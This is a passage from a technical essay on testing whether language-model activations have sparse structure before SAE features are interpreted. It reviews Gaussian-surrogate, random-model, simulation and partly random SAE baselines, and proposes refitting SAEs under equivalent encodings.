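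The encoding problem does arise in another of their methods, which multiplies each latent by a variable such as the time period so that lasso can detect a difference that reverses over time. Suppose a latent's effect is $b$ before 2011 and $-b$ afterwards. If the earlier period is coded as 1 and the later period as 0, as in their experiment, the exact coefficients are $-b$ for the latent and $2b$ for the product. If the periods are coded as 1 and −1, a single coefficient of $b$ on the product is enough.

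The method is also reaching economics, where Kolesár and colleagues measured lasso's fragility. Slides from a 2026 summer meeting of the US National Bureau of Economic Research recommend generating hypotheses from text and other unstructured data, and cite Movva and colleagues as an example. A researcher who adopts the method could train several SAEs with different seeds and dictionary sizes, repeat the selection with each, and see which hypotheses recur. Varying the size matters because absorption can occur in every run, and changing only the seed would then reproduce the same omission.

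## Testing for sparse structure before interpreting features

Training an SAE always produces a dictionary, even if the activations have no sparse structure. In a regression, an analyst can check the sparsity assumption by comparing lasso with OLS, as the Hausman and residual tests do. SAEs have no equivalent of OLS, so researchers have compared them with artificial data, untrained language models and SAEs whose weights are partly random. Few of these comparisons test whether the activations have sparse structure.

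### Why the regression tests do not carry over

Both regression tests rely on OLS, which provides no benchmark when there are more regressors than observations. The inner problem of an SAE has more regressors than observations, for example 4,096 atoms for the 768 entries of each activation. More data doesn't help, since every new activation adds 4,096 unknowns but only 768 equations.

A close fit is weak evidence of sparse structure, because the SAE learns its dictionary. Barman, Bhattacharyya and Ghoshal (2016), in *Testing Sparsity over Known and Unknown Bases*, note that any single vector is perfectly sparse in a dictionary that contains it. Asking whether a set of vectors is sparse in some dictionary is informative only when there are more vectors than atoms and fewer active latents than dimensions.

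They also devised a formal test for this case. The null hypothesis is that some dictionary of $M$ atoms reproduces every vector exactly using at most $k$ atoms and nearly preserves the length of sparse codes (an isometry condition like the one Nelson and colleagues estimate on trained SAEs). The test uses only random low-dimensional projections of the vectors. With high probability, it accepts the hypothesis if it is true and rejects it if the vectors are not even approximately sparse in any such dictionary.

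The test's guarantee requires $(k/M)^{1/8}$ to be below 1/100, where $k$ is the number of active latents and $M$ is the number of dictionary atoms. With 64 active latents, the dictionary would need more than $10^{17}$ atoms. For an SAE with 40 active latents out of 4,096, the quantity is 0.56. Passing the test also wouldn't show which dictionary is the right one, since the test only checks whether one exists.

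A simpler test is to look at how the error falls as more latents become active. If the activations had one correct sparse decomposition, the curve might bend sharply at the correct number of latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reports a smooth curve with no such bend, and presents this as some evidence against a single correct decomposition. The evidence is weak, because concepts that differ widely in strength would also produce a smooth curve, with each additional latent reducing the error slightly less than the one before.

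### Gaussian data with the same covariance

A more direct null hypothesis is that the activations contain nothing beyond their average $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. To test it, a researcher can generate surrogate data

$$h^* = \mu + \Sigma^{1/2} g$$

where the entries of $g$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The researcher then trains the same kind of SAE on the real activations and on the surrogates, with the same number of active latents, and compares the errors.

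Whitening turns the surrogates into standard normal data, which have the same distribution after any rotation. A dictionary $D$ therefore achieves the same average error on them as $QD$ for every rotation $Q$, so no orientation of the dictionary fits the data better than another.

Suppose half of a set of two-dimensional activations lie on the first axis, at 1.41 or −1.41, and the other half lie on the second axis at the same distances. Standard normal data have the same mean and covariance. The table shows how much of the squared length an SAE fails to reconstruct when it has one active latent and four atoms that point both ways along two perpendicular lines.

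| Data | Atoms along the axes | Atoms turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Activations on the axes | 0% | 50% |
| Gaussian surrogates | 18% | 18% |

An SAE passes this test if it reconstructs the real activations clearly better than it reconstructs the surrogates. This would show that the activations are not Gaussian, but sparse directions are only one possible reason. An SAE could also pass because the activations form clusters, or because concepts fill circles, where many rotated sets of atoms work equally well. An SAE can therefore pass even if its choice of atoms is arbitrary.

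Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made a small comparison of this kind in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They simulated activations with 512 features in 256 dimensions, about five of them active at a time, then trained L1-penalized SAEs on the simulated activations and on Gaussian data. At the same explained variance, the codes for the simulated activations were much sparser than those for the Gaussian data. The gap was smaller for GloVe vectors, an older way to represent words as lists of numbers.

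Their Gaussian data matched the mean and standard deviation of the originals, but they do not mention matching the correlations between coordinates. Some of the gap for GloVe may therefore come from correlations alone. McCann's noise for the bracket model did match the correlations, but McCann trained that SAE on real activations, not on the noise. No published study appears to train SAEs on surrogates with the full covariance of a language model's activations, although this would take no more compute than an ordinary training run.

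### Untrained models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers deliberately ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research needs similar checks, in which a researcher runs the whole analysis on a network known to lack the mechanism in question, such as one with random weights, to see whether the analysis still produces an explanation.

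Heap and colleagues did this for SAEs using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights in each matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output, and another randomised these too. A third version used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector at every token, so a repeated token had a different vector each time.

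They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents on each version and sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A language model described each latent from examples, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other text activated that latent. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

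Many latents in the randomised models are easy to describe because they respond to a single token. In layer 20 of a fully randomised Pythia-6.9B, one latent was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Heap and colleagues therefore measured the variety of tokens that activate each latent. This variety grew from layer to layer in the trained model but not in the randomised ones. Only the trained model had latents that responded to varied tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

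The null hypothesis here is that training the language model made no difference to the score. Sparse structure can exist even if this hypothesis is true, because text is already sparse, with each position containing one token out of tens of thousands. If the input is $Dz$ for a sparse code $z$, a random matrix $W$ turns it into $(WD)z$, which has the same code but different atoms. An SAE that finds single-token latents in an untrained model may therefore be describing that model correctly.

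Random networks may also create apparent sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed their simulated activations and the Gaussian data through a small random network, the two sets of outputs were almost equally easy to encode sparsely. Real activations could therefore be easier to encode sparsely than Gaussian surrogates simply because they have passed through nonlinear layers. Heap and colleagues leave open whether their results on Pythia come from sparsity that the network preserves or sparsity that it creates.

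Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their seed experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. In the trained model, a large share of latents reappeared in nearly every run across a wide range of matching thresholds. In the random model, this share fell sharply and most latents were unstable, yet automatic descriptions of them could still score highly. Agreement between runs therefore distinguished the two models where description scores might not have.

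The random model's activations may have sparse structure despite this collapse. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and the SAEs in the main experiments had 16,384 latents. If the random model mostly represents individual tokens, an SAE of that size can't have a separate atom for each one, and different runs may learn atoms for different tokens. Repeating the experiment with more latents than tokens would test this explanation.

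If an SAE is stable on the trained model and unstable on the random one, its reproducible atoms depend on something the model learned. They could still be wrong in the same way in every run, for example because of absorption or too few active latents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges that beating a random network is a weak test, since several incompatible explanations may all pass it.

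The paper also suggests narrower comparisons, such as randomising one block of the network or using a partly trained checkpoint. It suggests randomly rotating the representation too, but that would check how an SAE trains, since the best possible codes stay the same after rotation.

### Simulations with known features

Neither kind of control has a list of true features to compare with the atoms. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) simulated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct average sparsity, and counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some atom was above 0.8.

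When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features; BatchTopK found 3. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find the features.

In a second simulation, some features were far more common than others, as in real text. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Explained variance therefore could not be used to tell which SAE had found more of the true features. In a separate benchmark with correlated features, a TopK SAE and a BatchTopK SAE both explained about 89% of the variance, but the average cosine between true features and their best matches was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK.

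The null hypothesis in such a simulation is that the method recovers no more features than chance would. Rejecting it shows that the method can work on data like the simulated data, but not that a language model's activations have the same structure. The recovery rates may also differ for a language model's activations. The number of active features in the simulation was a fifth of the number of dimensions, compared with 7% for the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B with 160 active latents. This makes recovery harder in the simulation, but the features occur independently, which makes it easier.

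### Partly random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well an SAE scores on real activations when it can learn only some of its weights. They froze either the atoms or the encoder weights at random values and trained the rest. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the atoms could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, of which 160 are active on average. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, where chance accuracy is 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language its people speak. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving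 the others.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Atoms within cosine 0.80 of their start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Atoms within cosine 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Atoms within cosine 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Frozen atoms | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Frozen atoms, drawn with the activations' covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
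| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Automatic descriptions of the latents scored 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the partly random SAEs match fully trained ones, so the usual scores can't be used to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the scores, not a judgment on SAEs.

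The word "match" is too strong, because no single baseline in the table comes close on every measure. Frozen atoms are the best baseline for probing, and soft-frozen atoms are the best for editing. Korznikov and colleagues ran significance tests on three models and layers, with three training runs each. The fully trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30.

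The soft-frozen SAE is also only partly random, because its atoms can still move substantially from their starting directions. An atom with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction has turned by 37 degrees, so it can have a cosine of 0.6 with any one direction perpendicular to the start. The best match among 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an atom with this restriction has practically no chance of coming within 37 degrees of a given feature, but it can still learn a large component along one. The editing score falls as the restriction tightens, and it falls furthest when the atoms cannot move at all.

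On Llama-3-8B, one baseline explained none of the variance and probed at chance, but it scored 0.485 at editing, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.527. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it preserves all the other facts. These similar scores therefore mean that neither SAE edits well, not that random atoms are as good as learned ones.

The probing result is more damaging. An SAE with frozen atoms reaches an accuracy of 0.692, which is 0.192 above chance, and training the atoms raises it only to 0.721. The SAE with frozen atoms still trains its encoder, which determines when each latent is active, and the test can pick the best of 73,728 latents. High probing accuracy from a single latent is therefore weak evidence that the atoms are meaningful. If an SAE clearly beats all the baselines, its training has found something that random directions don't provide, though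 other dictionaries might beat them too.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses the risk of false selections when choosing from so many latents. It uses Model-X knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the latents that keep their correlations but carry no extra information about the label. The null hypothesis for each latent is that it is irrelevant to the label once the other latents are known. The method selects a latent only if it outperforms its copy by a large enough margin, which is set to limit the expected share of false selections. It first discards latents with low average activation, which could exclude rare but important ones. It also takes the dictionary as given, so a latent could pass even if another equally good dictionary didn't contain it.

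Korznikov and colleagues also found that a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end. After 10%, many of its atoms still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their random starting directions. This makes it more plausible that McCann's atoms matched because the SAEs shared a starting point. Any test based on agreement between runs should therefore use different starting weights for each run.

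### Searching for a sparse rotation

Factor analysis, an older relative of dictionary learning, explains many variables by a few hidden factors. The fit determines the factors only up to a rotation, so analysts traditionally choose a rotation that makes the result sparse, using a criterion such as varimax or the L1 norm. A researcher can use the same idea to test activations for sparse structure by whitening them, searching for the rotation that minimizes their average L1 norm, and repeating the search on Gaussian surrogates. The null hypothesis is that the best rotation of the activations is no sparser than that of the surrogates.

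For the activations on two axes described earlier, the average L1 norm is 1.41 in the original coordinates and 2 after a 45-degree rotation. For the Gaussian surrogates, it is about 1.60 at every angle. The activations pass the test because their minimum is lower than 1.60, and the search also finds the correct axes. The search must also be run on the surrogates because, in a finite sample, some rotation always looks sparser than the rest by chance.

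This test can miss sparse structure because a rotation provides only as many factors as there are dimensions, while superposition involves more. The three concepts whose directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane are an example. Exactly one is present in each activation, so a dictionary of three atoms needs only one active latent, and the data are as sparse as possible. But the average L1 norm in two perpendicular coordinates is between 1.24 and 1.29 at every angle, above the 1.13 for Gaussian data with the same covariance, so the test would find no sparse structure. Passing the test would be good evidence of sparse directions if a check ruled out other departures from a Gaussian distribution, but failing it would not count against an SAE.

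### A proposal: refit under equivalent encodings

None of these tests shows whether the atoms depend on the encoding. The lasso study by Kolesár and colleagues suggests measuring this directly by retraining the SAE under several equivalent encodings and counting the atoms that reappear. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established method.

The researcher would first fix the model, layer, text and dictionary size, and write down the conclusions to test. One might be that switching off a certain latent makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests. The list of encodings should also be fixed in advance, because the range of results tends to widen as more are tried. It should contain changes that someone might reasonably make, since an extreme stretch could alter almost any dictionary. Besides the original activations, it could include the following four:

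| Encoding | What a difference from the original would indicate |
|---|---|
| A random rotation | an effect of the optimiser or starting weights, since the best codes do not change |
| Each coordinate multiplied by its gain in the next normalisation layer | dependence on how the model's own scaling enters the error |
| The direction of highest variance shrunk to the average variance of the others | dependence on one dominant direction |
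| Whitening | dependence on the variances and correlations of the activations |

The researcher would train SAEs from several random starts on each encoding, to separate the encoding's effect from ordinary variation between runs. Five starts for each of the five encodings makes 25 SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on a single GPU to train each of their SAEs, so the experiment would take roughly 300 GPU-hours at that size. TopK would keep the sparsity the same in every encoding. With an L1 penalty, the researcher would have to adjust the penalty's weight until the average number of active latents matched across encodings.

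The comparison would then have three steps:

1. Run all the SAEs on the same held-out text and match latents by the correlation between their activations, which does not depend on the coordinates. As a second check, convert the atoms back to the original coordinates and compute their cosines.
2. For each latent in a reference run, record how often it reappears in other runs with the same encoding and how often in runs with each of the others.
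3. Repeat the measurement behind each conclusion with the matching latent in every dictionary. Report the lowest and highest results, as Kolesár and colleagues did for their regression estimates, and count a missing match as a failure.

A latent that reappears in 90% of runs under both the original and the other encodings doesn't depend on the choices tried. One that reappears in 90% of runs with the original encoding but only 20% with the others is stable but not invariant, like a lasso estimate. If a latent reappears in only 20% of runs under both, the random start alone is enough to change it, and we can learn little about the encoding from the experiment.

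Results from Delisle and Tan suggest that shrinking the dominant direction could greatly increase agreement between runs. In models with massive activations, an average of 47 of an SAE's 50 most important latents had no match in a separate run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. They attribute this to the dominant direction having no unique sparse decomposition, so each run builds it from different atoms. When they removed this direction before training, the share of the top 50 that reappeared rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%, depending on the model. Because an encoding can affect how much runs agree, the design needs separate counts within and between encodings.

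The researcher should also apply the procedure to Gaussian surrogates and to an untrained model. If latents survive as often in these controls as in the trained model, their survival is not evidence of learned structure.

Even a latent that appears under every encoding could fail to match its label. Absorption can occur in any coordinates, so all 25 SAEs could have an "animal" latent that doesn't activate on dogs. The researcher would also need to vary the dictionary size and the type of SAE to have a chance of noticing this.
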